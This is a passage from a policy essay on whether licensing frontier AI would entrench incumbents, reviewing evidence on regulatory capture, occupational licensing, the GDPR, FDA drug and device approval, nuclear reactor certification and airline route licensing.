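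Firms can also use any of these channels to get weaker rules. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* (2014), Moss and Carpenter think that pressure to reduce regulation is now considerably more common than pressure to extend it. They call the result corrosive capture. One reason they give is that health, safety and environmental agencies now oversee many industries, so fewer regulators oversee only one. An AI licensing body would oversee a single industry, which would make it more like the agencies Stigler had in mind than like the Environmental Protection Agency.

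### When keeping sellers out helps

Restricting entry can also serve the public interest. *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (Hayne Leland, 1979) studies markets in which buyers can't judge quality. Suppose half the sellers make a good product that costs them $70 and is worth $100 to a buyer, while the other half make a poor one that costs $10 and is worth $20. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $60. The good sellers can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave, and buyers then pay no more than $20. Each remaining sale creates $10 of value, whereas the sale of a good product would have created $30. A licence that admits only good sellers would bring them back, and it would be worth having if it added less than $20 to the cost of each sale.

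In this argument the licence works by excluding some sellers, so exclusion alone can't count against it. Leland found that minimum standards help most where buyers are sensitive to quality but not to price, where quality costs little extra to provide, and where buyers place little value on a low-quality version. He also warned that an industry allowed to set its own standard would probably set it too high.

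The case for licensing is weaker for most AI products than for surgeons. Business customers can try several models before choosing one, and buyers could use voluntary certification to identify good models while the others stayed on sale. The case is stronger for defects that buyers would struggle to detect, such as hidden security flaws.

Certification is much less effective when the harm falls on third parties. A customer who wants help designing a pathogen will not mind that a model lacks a safety certificate. *General Theories of Regulation* (den Hertog, 1998) treats such external effects and information problems like Leland's as separate public-interest reasons for regulation. In the Cournot example, a $300 licence that everyone has to buy costs customers $850 and leaves the firms no better off. Having five fewer developers would make up for that loss if each imposed more than $170 of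 expected harm on outsiders. If the licence also made the remaining four safer, it would be justified at a lower level of harm.

### How to tell whether a rule is captured

A licence meant to protect the public can exclude the same firms as one meant to protect incumbents, so the exclusion alone does not show which kind it is. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars often infer capture from who benefits. For example, the economist W. Kip Viscusi observed in 1992 that large textile firms had stopped asking for changes to a workplace rule on cotton dust once they had paid to comply with it. He suggested that they now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule may also last because it is popular or because American laws are hard to change.

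They are similarly strict about a letter that scholars have often cited as proof that the railways captured the Interstate Commerce Commission. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the commission it had set up would come to see things the railways' way. The letter proves only that Olney expected the railways to capture the commission.

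The definition of capture that New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes from Carpenter and Moss is stricter than the everyday one, because the shift must be consistent or repeated and the industry must intend it. To diagnose capture, a critic has to:

1. define the public interest, in terms that others can dispute;
2. show that the rule, or the way officials apply it, moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
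3. show that the industry acted with that aim, and effectively enough to explain a good part of the shift.

A captured rule may still be worth keeping. Moss and Carpenter call capture weak if the rule still does more good than harm, and strong if the public would be better off without the rule. For example, if a safety rule prevents $10 million of harm, costs $4 million to follow and wastes another $3 million because of industry influence, the capture is weak. If the waste were $7 million, the capture would be strong, and the government should fix or repeal the rule. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is quite rare, but they accept that good evidence on capture is still scarce.

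For an AI licence, the hardest part of the test for capture would probably be defining the public interest. Suppose a developer lobbies for mandatory biosecurity testing that most startups cannot afford. Someone who thinks the models pose little danger will conclude that the rule departs from the public interest, while someone who fears an engineered pandemic will conclude that it serves it. They could disagree about whether this was capture even if they agreed about everything the developer did.

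## What do occupational licences and privacy rules do to competition?

In the made-up Cournot market, a $300 licence cut the number of firms from nine to four. To measure this effect in real markets, economists compare similar sellers who faced different rules. American states provide many such comparisons because they often license different occupations. The nearest equivalent in the software industry is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect in 2018. It imposed new compliance costs on digital firms of every size, though it doesn't require them to get a licence to handle personal data.

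### Licences for workers

Around 1960, about 5% of American workers needed a licence. By 2019 the share was close to 25%, according to *How Much of a Barrier to Entry Is Occupational Licensing?* (Blair and Chung, 2019). *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (Kleiner and Krueger, 2013) put it at 29%, using a national survey designed for the purpose. It also found that licensed workers earned about 18% more than others, while voluntary government certification had a much smaller effect on pay. If licences raised pay mainly by proving competence, certificates should do nearly as well, so the gap suggests that much of the extra pay comes from keeping other people out. However, people who get licences may also be more able or ambitious than those who don't, and some would have earned more anyway.

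Comparing areas on either side of a state border avoids part of this problem, because conditions are often similar while the licensing laws differ. Blair and Chung used such comparisons and found that licensing reduced the supply of labour in an occupation by 17% to 27% on average. *Occupational Licensing Effects on Firm Entry and Employment* (2020) found that firms were more likely to set up on the cheaper side of a border when the difference in licensing costs was larger.

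This is evidence that licences deter entry, but it also means border studies can exaggerate the total loss. Suppose 100 electricians work on each side of a border, and a new licence on one side leads ten of its electricians to move to the other. The licensed side then has 90 electricians, 18% fewer than the other side's 110, although nobody has left the trade.

In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2022) tested whether an occupation had higher wages and fewer workers in states where more of its members held licences, after adjusting for differences between occupations and between states. Dental assistants, for example, need a licence in Minnesota but not in Wisconsin, and opticians need one in Texas but not in Louisiana. Kleiner and Soltas estimated that moving an occupation from entirely unlicensed to entirely licensed raised wages by 15% and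 hours per worker by 3%, but cut employment by 29%. Together, these estimates mean that customers bought roughly a quarter fewer hours of work.

They then estimated whether the gain in quality was worth the higher prices and required training. Customers were willing to pay more for licensed workers, enough to offset 80% of the increase in prices. Higher wages made up for only 60% of what the training cost workers. Overall, licensing reduced the value that customers and workers together got from the occupation by about 12%, and workers bore 70% of that loss.

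Workers already in an occupation may lobby for a licensing rule that makes workers worse off overall. Kleiner and Soltas point out that if the law grandfathers these workers, the training costs fall on people who enter later. The four exempt firms in the Cournot example gained in the same way.

The 12% loss applies to occupations that some states license and others don't, where the case for licensing is presumably most doubtful. Kleiner and Soltas also extrapolated to occupations that every state licenses, such as physicians and lawyers, and estimated that a licence raises what customers will pay by 50%, which would make it worthwhile. They estimated no increase for occupations that no state licenses, such as waiters and cashiers. These extrapolations are much shakier than the main result, but they are a reason not to treat 12% as the loss from licensing in general.

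*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) examines a large online platform where people hire professionals for home improvements. Demand responded more to a professional's reviews than to a licence that the platform had verified. The 2020 version of the study also compared states and occupations with stricter and looser licensing rules. Stricter rules were associated with less competition and higher prices, but customers gave no better ratings and were no more likely to use the platform again.

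These results are strong evidence against licences for work that customers can judge, but they are less informative about hidden dangers. A homeowner can tell whether a new tap leaks, but not whether the wiring behind a wall will start a fire in ten years, so a review written the week after the job won't reflect that risk. Kleiner and Soltas's method has a similar limit, because they value quality by what customers will pay and assume that nobody else is affected. They acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong for construction, where a careless worker can injure a passer-by.

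### A licence that saved lives

Deaths are a better measure of whether a safety rule works than reviews are. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 American states and at least a dozen cities and towns began requiring midwives to hold a licence. Women typically gave birth at home with one doctor or midwife in charge, so researchers can link a birth's outcome to the person who attended it more directly than in a modern hospital. Midwifery in these places had also been completely unregulated before the laws, whereas most modern studies of health care can only examine small changes to existing rules.

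*Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared states that adopted licensing laws at different times and found that licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7% to 8%. About 700 women died per 100,000 live births in the early decades of the twentieth century, so licensing prevented roughly 50 deaths per 100,000 births. Infant deaths may also have fallen modestly.

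Anderson and colleagues concluded that improvements in antiseptic technique over the same years did not explain the drop in maternal deaths they attributed to the laws. Better technique should also have reduced deaths from tetanus, and from bacterial infections unrelated to childbirth, when the laws arrived, so they checked both. The effect also remained when they allowed each state to have its own trend over time.

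The politics of these laws gave reason to suspect capture. Doctors competed with midwives for patients and forcefully blamed them for childbed fever, an infection that caused about half of maternal deaths. Several prominent doctors wanted to abolish midwifery. Yet studies at the time found that mothers died more often when attended by doctors than by trained midwives. Midwives, many of them black or foreign-born, had too little political influence to answer the campaign effectively. The doctors fit Yandle's description of bootleggers, but the laws still saved lives. In Moss and Carpenter's terms, any capture was probably weak, though a full assessment would also have to count the harm to midwives who could no longer work and to families who had relied on them.

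The laws also varied widely. California required midwives to graduate from a recognised school and pass an exam. Mississippi required neither, and judged applicants on their character, cleanliness and intelligence. North Carolina had no licence until 1935 but ordered midwives to wash their hands before touching a patient. The 7% to 8% figure is an average across strict and lenient licensing laws, so it doesn't show that a demanding licence was necessary. A simple hygiene rule might have achieved some of the same benefit while excluding fewer people.

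### Europe's privacy law

The GDPR applies to any firm that processes the personal data of people in the EU, wherever the firm is based. Fines can reach 4% of a firm's worldwide revenue. Firms of all sizes had to review how they used data, update their privacy policies and often pay for legal advice, so the law is a fair test of whether compliance costs burden small firms more than large ones.

Websites rely on outside vendors for services such as advertising, visitor statistics and video. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded the vendors used by more than 27,000 popular websites just before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018, and 13 more times by the end of that year. One week after the GDPR took effect, the average site had cut its vendors from 14.5 to 12.4. Sites tended to keep the biggest vendors,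 so the market became more concentrated, as measured by the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (the sum of the squares of the vendors' market shares).

| Type of vendor | Change in concentration after 1 week | Change after 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| All vendors | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | +3.8% | −3.6% |

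Google and Facebook accounted for all of the initial increase in concentration. Among the remaining vendors, concentration fell by 6%. Websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

Compliance costs don't fully explain this. The websites were the vendors' customers, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that such customers may prefer a large vendor because its product is better or because it seems legally safer. A small vendor could therefore have complied fully and still lost business.

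By the end of 2018 the increase had disappeared everywhere except in advertising and a few small categories. This is only partly reassuring. Vendor use had been growing by about 6% a year, so even after returning to its starting level it may have been lower than it would otherwise have been. Johnson and colleagues had no unaffected websites to compare with, since even American sites had to treat European visitors carefully, and they trust their one-week figures more than the later ones. Enforcement was also weak, and regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020. Websites may have dropped vendors because they expected fines, then taken the vendors back when no fines came. They could not have done this if each vendor had needed a licence to operate.

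The most dramatic estimate comes from Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), who followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They concluded that GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and cut the arrival of new ones by 47%. They were more worried about the missing new apps than about those that left, which mostly had few users. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall, because developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed. They estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps.

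The loss of a third of apps probably overstates the law's effect. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out that Google was clearing outdated and low-quality apps from its store at the time. The number of apps began to drop in late March 2018, two months before the law took effect, and nearly 117,000 disappeared in a single day. Apple's store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law, a similar share to before.

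The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss, because the number of new apps halved on Apple's store as well. But the decline started in 2017 on both stores. Janßen and colleagues think developers were anticipating the law, although a general slowdown in the app business would look much the same. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These direct effects are substantial, but well short of a lost generation of apps. The data end in October 2019, so they can't show whether the number of new apps later recovered.

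More recent work mostly finds the same pattern, but with smaller effects. CNIL's *GDPR* (2025), a literature review by the French privacy regulator, cites a study by Frey and Presidente in which technology firms' profits fell by 2.1% and their sales didn't fall. CNIL enforces the law, so it has some interest in finding the costs modest, but it accepts that big companies find compliance easier. It also warns that results from advertising technology exaggerate the cost to the rest of the economy, because that sector depends unusually heavily on personal data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the burden in Frey and Presidente's study fell disproportionately on smaller firms. It also cites an estimate by Demirer and colleagues that European firms cut the data they stored by 26%, and the data they processed by 15%, relative to American ones.

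At least one study found a contrary result. In *Data rule hanging over platform competition*, Yang (2025) found that the GDPR reduced concentration among social media companies in the EU between 2015 and 2020, with a stronger effect on large companies. In a related thesis, Yang found that the effect faded after 2020. The 2015 start date is a reason for caution, because the EU did not adopt the law until 2016 and any earlier effect would have required firms to react to a draft. Still, a privacy law could plausibly hurt the companies that collect the most data.

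Reviewers of the research on the GDPR have mostly judged its effects to be negative. Yun (2024), in *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation (GDPR)*, reviewed 31 studies and found modest gains in privacy alongside fewer startups, less innovation and more concentration. Martin and von Grafenstein also reviewed the literature and found significant flaws in some of the better-known papers, but still concluded that the law was, on balance, harming innovation in Europe.

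*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an "uncomfortable fit" between this evidence and Stigler's claim that industries acquire the regulation they want. That goes too far because it infers capture from who benefited, a mistake Carpenter and Moss warn against. The same work says the EU drafted the GDPR to protect people's rights. The evidence is at least as consistent with regulation that creates a barrier to entry without having been captured by industry.

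### What carries over to AI

Costly entry rules reduced the number of sellers in most of these studies, and a costly AI licence would probably do the same among the developers it covered. The studies' percentages don't apply to AI, partly because an occupational licence binds individuals. Each electrician has to train for years, and a large employer can't spread one licence over a thousand workers, whereas an AI company could spread the cost of one licence over all its customers.

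The effect of losing sellers also depends on how many there were to begin with. In the Cournot model, if 290 out of 1,000 sellers leave, the margin rises from about 10 cents to 14 cents. If two out of seven leave, which is also 29%, it rises from $12.50 to $16.67. Frontier AI is much closer to the second case, so losing one or two developers could matter more than a large fall in the number of electricians.

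The GDPR is closer to AI in subject than occupational licensing is, but its design is less like that of most AI licensing proposals. It covered firms of every size, while most of the proposals would cover only a few large developers. A startup below the threshold would not have to pay for compliance, so the finding that small firms suffered most under the GDPR doesn't apply to it directly. That finding would apply to the Blumenthal-Hawley outline, which set no minimum size.

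Exempt startups might still lose customers, as small web vendors apparently did. When a hospital chooses between a licensed model and a cheaper one from an exempt startup, its lawyers may well prefer the licensed model, even if the startup's is just as safe for the purpose. A threshold doesn't prevent this, and the lost customers could matter more than the cost of the licence if businesses came to treat a licence as a mark of quality. Supporters of licensing have mostly answered the objection about compliance costs, but they also need to answer this one.

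These studies provide the weakest evidence on the main intended benefit of AI licensing, which is preventing serious harm. Most of them measure quality as customers experience it, or don't measure it at all. The midwifery study did measure deaths, but childbirth killed enough women every year for researchers to detect a fall of 7% or 8%. Nobody could evaluate a licence against rare catastrophes that way. If a licence cut the annual chance of an AI disaster from 2% to 1%, the chance of getting through ten years without one would rise from about 82% to 90%. A decade without a disaster would be the most likely outcome with or without the licence, so it would be very little evidence that the licence had worked.

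## Has premarket approval concentrated the drug, device and nuclear industries?

Unlike an electrician's licence or the GDPR, premarket approval makes a company wait while a regulator judges evidence about a particular product, so it is closer to what Altman and Marcus proposed in 2023. New drugs, high-risk medical devices and nuclear reactors have needed approval in the United States for decades. In drugs and devices, the requirement clearly deterred small and inexperienced firms. Its effect on nuclear power is harder to establish, because reactors are so expensive to build that few companies might have tried even without it.

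### Drugs

Before 1962, an American company had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe. If the FDA did not object in time, usually within 60 days, the company could start selling it. Amendments to the drug law in 1962 required companies to wait for the FDA's approval and to show through controlled trials that their drugs worked. An official who was unsure about a drug could now keep it off the market by doing nothing.

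Congress acted because of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, most of them in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept it off the American market by asking for better evidence of safety, as the existing law allowed. Thalidomide is therefore a good argument for premarket safety review, but a weak one for the effectiveness requirement that Congress added afterwards.

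Sam Peltzman studied the results in 1973 by counting new chemical entities, meaning drugs whose active ingredient nobody had sold before. Companies introduced about 42 a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman concluded that the decline in new drugs cost consumers substantially more than the amendments saved them. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, developing a drug cost an estimated $24 million by 1976, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, and took most of a decade instead of a couple of years.

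The timing supports him, since the average fell from 44 a year in the four years up to 1962 to 17 in the next four. But some economists challenged his conclusion, including McGuire, Nelson and Spavins in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1975). A 1977 essay in *Regulation*, a magazine then published by the American Enterprise Institute, described the "exceedingly chilly reception" that studies of this kind got from the policy community.

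One problem is that the count includes drugs that didn't work, which the amendments were meant to stop. Peltzman thought there had been few of these, because doctors had not abandoned the older drugs after trying them. However, a doctor can't easily tell from a few patients whether a drug works, since many patients recover anyway. When the FDA reviewed some 3,400 products it had allowed onto the market between 1938 and 1962, it found about 30% ineffective. So the amendments had a benefit that Peltzman's method would tend to miss, although this doesn't show that the benefit was worth the cost.

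The slowdown may also have occurred because scientists were running out of easy discoveries. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, allowed for this by comparing American companies with trends in Britain, where a scientific slowdown should have appeared too. Thomas found that FDA regulation caused "devastating reductions" in research productivity at smaller American firms. The largest firms' productivity fell only moderately, and they apparently benefited overall because the sales they gained from the loss of competitors outweighed their research losses. Britain also tightened its drug controls after thalidomide, though less severely, so the comparison may understate the effect.

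This is the best historical evidence for the moat claim about AI licensing, and it fits Hviid and Olczak's theory that firms that survive a costly rule can profit from it. It is not good evidence for the capture claim. In the years before the amendments, senators attacked the drug industry's prices and advertising in hearings, and the industry then lost many existing products in the FDA's review. A neutral regulator might also approve products from large, old firms more quickly just because its staff know those firms' work better.

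The FDA now tries to help small companies by waiving the review fee on the first application from a company with fewer than 500 employees. The fee is otherwise more than $4 million for an application that includes clinical data. The waiver is useful but doesn't change much, because the trials can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Even so, small biotechnology companies now discover many new drugs, which they often sell or license to a larger company that can pay for the final trials and deal with the FDA. For example, Gilead bought Pharmasset, which had fewer than 100 employees, for about $11 billion while Pharmasset's hepatitis C drug was still in trials. The FDA approved the drug in 2013. Premarket approval seems to have concentrated the later stages of the business much more than drug discovery.

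AI startups might likewise sell their work to a licensed developer instead of closing, which would preserve some of their innovation but not the competition they provide. They would probably get worse terms than Pharmasset did. A patent protects a drug through years of trials, but an AI model may be out of date within months, so its developer can't wait long for a good offer.

### Medical devices

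Since 1976 the FDA has sorted medical devices into three classes by risk. The maker of a Class I device generally only has to register its facility, while the maker of a Class II device usually has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. A Class III device generally needs full premarket approval based on clinical evidence. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) cites average costs of $24 million for the Class II route and $75 million for Class III. These figures come from a survey of 204 mostly early-stage firms, which may have had some incentive to exaggerate.

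The Class II test favours imitators, because a company with a new kind of product has nothing to compare it with. Pioneers are at a disadvantage in Class III as well. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first company to seek approval for a new kind of high-risk device waited 7.2 months (34%) longer than those that followed, which implies waits of about 28 and 21 months. Stern estimated that a delay of this length adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing such a device to market. Small firms were also less likely to be pioneers, perhaps because they were less able to afford the wait.

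The delay seems to have arisen mainly because nobody had settled what evidence the FDA wanted. It had little to do with how novel the technology was. After the FDA published guidance on nine kinds of device, approval times for later entrants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, according to an account of Stern's work from the Smith School of Business.

Stern's results suggest that the leading AI developers might pay to work out the tests and that later developers would then have an easier time, whereas the standard objection to AI licensing assumes that approval benefits the first firms in a market and burdens newcomers. But a startup trying an unusual approach to AI would also be a pioneer, and would have less money to survive the delay.

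Rogers looked at what happened when the FDA moved whole types of device into a lower class. Twelve types moved from Class III to Class II on the FDA's own initiative, and many more moved from Class II to Class I. Rogers compared each with similar types whose class had not changed.

| Outcome | Class III to II | Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| New firms | +600% in FDA submissions | +72% in patent filings |
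| Price of procedures using the device | No clear change | −32% |
| Hospitalisations linked to the device | No clear change, possibly a rise | −61% to −71% |

The 600% increase started from a low base. A typical device type attracted one new firm every ten years before the change, and about seven every ten years afterwards. This is still a large effect, and the details support the idea that experience with a regulator can protect incumbents. Submissions of new devices rose by about 850% among the firms with the least experience of FDA delays, but by only about 50% among those with the most. Rogers also checked a sample of 20 new makers of spinal implants and found that only one was a subsidiary of an older firm.

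The fall in prices is less certain. Rogers used a language model to match devices with the medical procedures that rely on them, and found that prices fell 32% across 15 device types. When professional medical coders did the matching, which covered 48 types, the fall was about 13%. Rogers prefers the language model's matches because three other language models rated them more accurate.

The improvement in safety after the move to Class I is surprising. Rogers argues that the makers of many Class II devices could defend themselves in court by showing that they had complied with FDA rules, and that they became more careful when they lost this defence in Class I. Two other findings fit this explanation. Safety improved most among large firms, which have more to lose in a lawsuit, and it did not improve after a 2015 round of deregulation, which affected devices whose makers had already lost the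 defence.

This somewhat supports Sarah Myers West's worry about AI licences that shield their holders from liability. Developers with that protection might take less care.

However, Rogers's results are not a good argument for leaving frontier AI unregulated. The FDA chose to reclassify devices that had turned out to be relatively safe, and their makers had learned over many years how they fail. Rogers estimates that moving a device from Class III to Class II stops making it more dangerous once the device is about 30 years old, and that the move to Class I does so at 63 years. These are rough estimates from straight-line fits, but no frontier model is anywhere near either age. Rogers also considers premarket review a compelling approach for high-risk, groundbreaking products.

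Europe, by contrast, has tightened its rules for devices. Manufacturers say that this has reduced innovation, but *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* points out that until recently the claim rested largely on their own reports. A plausible mechanism, described in a 2026 economic model, is that a longer assessment uses up part of a device's patent term. In the model, three extra years of protection for the riskiest devices would increase development effort aimed at Europe by about 13%. This is a calculation and does not show that Europe has lost firms.

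### Nuclear reactors

A company that wants to sell a standard reactor design in the United States can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to certify it. Whoever builds a plant then needs a licence for the site. NuScale, a startup from Oregon, applied for certification of a small reactor at the end of 2016. The NRC (2020) finished its technical review in August 2020, within the 42 months it had planned, and completed the certification in January 2023. It was only the seventh design the NRC had cleared (McDermott, 2023).

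NuScale Power spent more than $500 million and 2 million hours of labour developing the information for its reactor design application. Few startups could afford this. Fluor, a large engineering company, backed NuScale, and the Department of Energy's *NRC Approves First U.S. Small Modular Reactor Design* (2020) credits the approval to more than $400 million in federal funding.

The regulator's bill was only a small part of the cost. The NRC has spent an average of 179,395 staff hours on each design certification. At the current standard rate of $337 an hour, an average review would cost about $60 million, roughly an eighth of what NuScale spent on its application. Similarly, the NRC's *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews* (2015) says that most of an $800 million estimate for another reactor was the designer's own cost of developing and testing the design.

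The NRC has an obvious interest in making this argument, but the argument is at least partly right. Any responsible company would test a reactor before selling it, even without a regulator. The $500 million is therefore an upper limit on what approval cost NuScale, and nobody knows how much less it would have spent otherwise. Likewise, an AI developer's spending on safety tests can't all count as a cost of licensing if the developer would have run many of the tests anyway.

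The NRC did not authorise the construction of any new power reactors between 1978 and 2012, a gap its critics often cite. For most of that period, it received few applications. Demand for electricity had begun to grow much more slowly in the 1970s, and utilities cancelled dozens of planned reactors. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania then turned much of the public against nuclear power.

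Companies that did get approval still struggled. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which the NRC licensed in 2012, cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate, and opened about seven years late. The owners of a similar licensed project in South Carolina abandoned it in 2017. NuScale's first planned plant, for a Utah-based group of utilities, was also cancelled after the design had been certified. The expected price of its electricity had risen by about half, and too few utilities had signed up. According to Atomic Insights' *Why did the Carbon Free Power Project get cancelled?*, the group had only just applied for permission to begin limited work on the site.

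These failures suggest that building costs and weak demand mattered more than design approval. Regulation could still be partly to blame, because safety rules also raise those costs, particularly when the rules change during construction. Nuclear power is therefore weak evidence for either side of the argument about AI licensing. Approval might have a more visible effect on a software company, which doesn't need ten years and $30 billion to deliver its product to its first customer.

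A clearer problem was that the rules suited one technology. The NRC's main licensing rules date from 1956 and were written for reactors cooled by ordinary water, as nearly all American power reactors are. A company with a different design had to ask for exemptions from rules that made no sense for it. The established designs had this advantage because they came first, so nobody needed to lobby for it. An AI licence could have the same effect if its tests were designed only for frontier models that resemble today's chatbots.

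Since 2024 the government has tried to remove several of these barriers. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required lower fees and faster reviews, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) counted 30 of the Act's 36 planned actions as complete by the end of November 2025. In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 called for fixed deadlines and a complete revision of the NRC's rules. In March 2026 the NRC (2026) issued Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules for any type of reactor. The rules took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*.

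A fee discount can save an applicant only a small share of its costs. Under the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), applicants with advanced reactors pay a reduced rate of $154 an hour for certain work. If this rate applied to every hour of an average design review, the applicant would save about $33 million, which is a lot for a startup but less than 7% of what NuScale spent on its application. An AI law that waived licence fees for small developers might also help them little if they still had to pay for the tests.

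The same rule shows a weakness of funding a regulator through fees. The standard rate rose from $318 to $337, mainly because many NRC employees had left, leaving the agency with fewer working hours over which to spread its costs. However, applicants now have more certainty, because since 1 October 2026 the NRC has set a maximum fee for each new application it accepts, and it can raise the maximum only if the applicant causes a delay.

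Other reforms aim to save time. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal from July that may be the biggest change to reactor licensing in a generation. Opponents of a reactor can request a contested hearing, which often used to take several years, and a new rule aims to finish most of these in about a year (announcement reprinted in Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). Another rule lets companies rely on safety work that the Department of Energy or the military has already accepted for a demonstration reactor. This should avoid duplication, but it will favour companies that have already won a place in a government programme.

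The NRC has also narrowed the role of its independent committee of safety experts, which will now concentrate on new designs and the most important safety issues (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). This may be a sensible use of the experts' time, but it also removes a check on the NRC's staff just as they come under pressure to approve reactors faster. It is too early to say whether the reforms have brought in new companies or made reactors less safe.

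Radiation from an American commercial power reactor has never caused a confirmed death among the public, and licensing is probably part of the reason. How much it has improved safety is hard to measure, because serious accidents are too rare to show whether reactors built under stricter rules are safer than those built under looser ones. Licensing also did not win lasting public trust, given how people reacted to Three Mile Island.

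### Would an agency like the FDA suit frontier AI?

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and historian of the FDA, helped write the strict test for capture. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell ask whether "approval regulation" would work for frontier models, by which they mean a rule that requires a minimum of experiments and makes a government licence depend at least partly on the results. They think simply copying the FDA would suit frontier AI poorly.

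Defining the product is part of the difficulty. The pill a patient buys is chemically the same as the one that passed its trials, but an AI developer may update a model every few weeks, and its customers can fine-tune it or connect it to new tools. A regulator would have to decide which changes need a new approval. Requiring approval for nearly all of them would hurt small developers most, because they have fewer staff to prepare applications. If few changes needed approval, the model people were using might soon have little in common with the approved one.

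Carpenter and Ezell also stress that nobody knows enough about the possible harms to put probabilities on them, or perhaps even to list them. A drug trial can measure an outcome researchers chose in advance, such as deaths from heart attacks. There is no equivalent trial for the risk that a model will help someone start a pandemic. This uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it also makes it hard to specify what a developer must prove, and Stern's results suggest that unclear requirements are what slow pioneers down.

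Harm from AI may also spread well beyond the people who use it, whereas a drug's side effects mostly affect the patients who take it. A trial on a few thousand volunteers would therefore miss much of the danger. One company is normally responsible for a drug's application, but one company may train an AI model, another may run it and a third may build it into an app, so it isn't obvious who should apply for approval or answer for a failure.

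Approving AI models only at release could also come too late. A drug in a laboratory can do little harm to the public, and the FDA oversees human trials long before the drug goes on sale. An AI model can do harm before its release, which is why Anderljung and colleagues saw a case for licensing development as well. Licensing development would cover more of the risk, but a startup would then need permission before it had anything to sell.

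Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval for AI. They suggest that regulators could learn from other kinds of AI regulation, and that better testing could solve some of these problems. Reporting and audits like those in the FRONTIER Act could come first, and approval could follow once a regulator could publish clear tests. This order would probably help new entrants, who would know what they had to prove before they spent money on proving it. The risk is that someone will build a dangerous model before the tests are ready.

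## How did licensing work out in airlines, trucking, broadcasting and hospitals?

For much of the twentieth century, an American company that wanted to start an airline or a trucking service had to show that the public needed one, whereas a drug company has to show the FDA that its product is safe and works. Most states still require proof of need for many new hospitals and clinics. Economists who distrust licensing tend to have these industries in mind. The record in airlines and trucking is about as bad as they suggest, but the hospital evidence is more mixed than either side usually admits.

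### The public convenience and necessity test

At common law, a company became a public carrier by offering to carry the public. By 1892, New York required railways to get a certificate first, and by 1895 it required the same of street railways, according to *Certificates of Convenience and Necessity* (1929). This made some sense for railways because track is expensive and can't be moved, so two parallel lines might ruin each other and leave a town with neither. Congress later applied the same requirement to interstate trucking (1935) and airlines (1938), where the argument was much weaker because a truck or a plane can move to another route.

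An applicant had to show that it could provide the service and that the "public convenience and necessity" required it. Existing firms could object at the hearing that they already met the demand, or that a newcomer would take business they depended on. The burden of proof was on the applicant, even if it was already in the industry. For example, the Arkansas Supreme Court held in *Ark. Motor Freight Line, Inc., v. Missouri Pacific Freight Transport Company* (1959) that a trucking company had to prove public need just to lift a restriction on what it carried along its own route.

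A company that planned to charge less than existing firms would draw most of its customers from them, so those firms could object by describing its whole business as traffic taken from them.

The law did not require regulators to side with the objectors. In *Interstate Com. Comm'n v. Parker* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court said the commission could grant a certificate even if existing carriers could have provided the service. "Necessity" was vague enough to allow a great deal of competition or almost none, and for decades regulators mostly chose to allow little.

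### Airlines

The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. Congress set up this system in 1938, when there were 16 trunk airlines, the main scheduled carriers. FindLaw (1998) recounts that people thought the young industry needed protection and subsidy to develop while railways still dominated travel. The CAB grandfathered all 16 airlines. Over the next four decades it rejected nearly a hundred petitions from would-be entrants and admitted no new trunk airlines, although it let smaller carriers serve small towns. Mergers had reduced the 16 to about ten by 1978.

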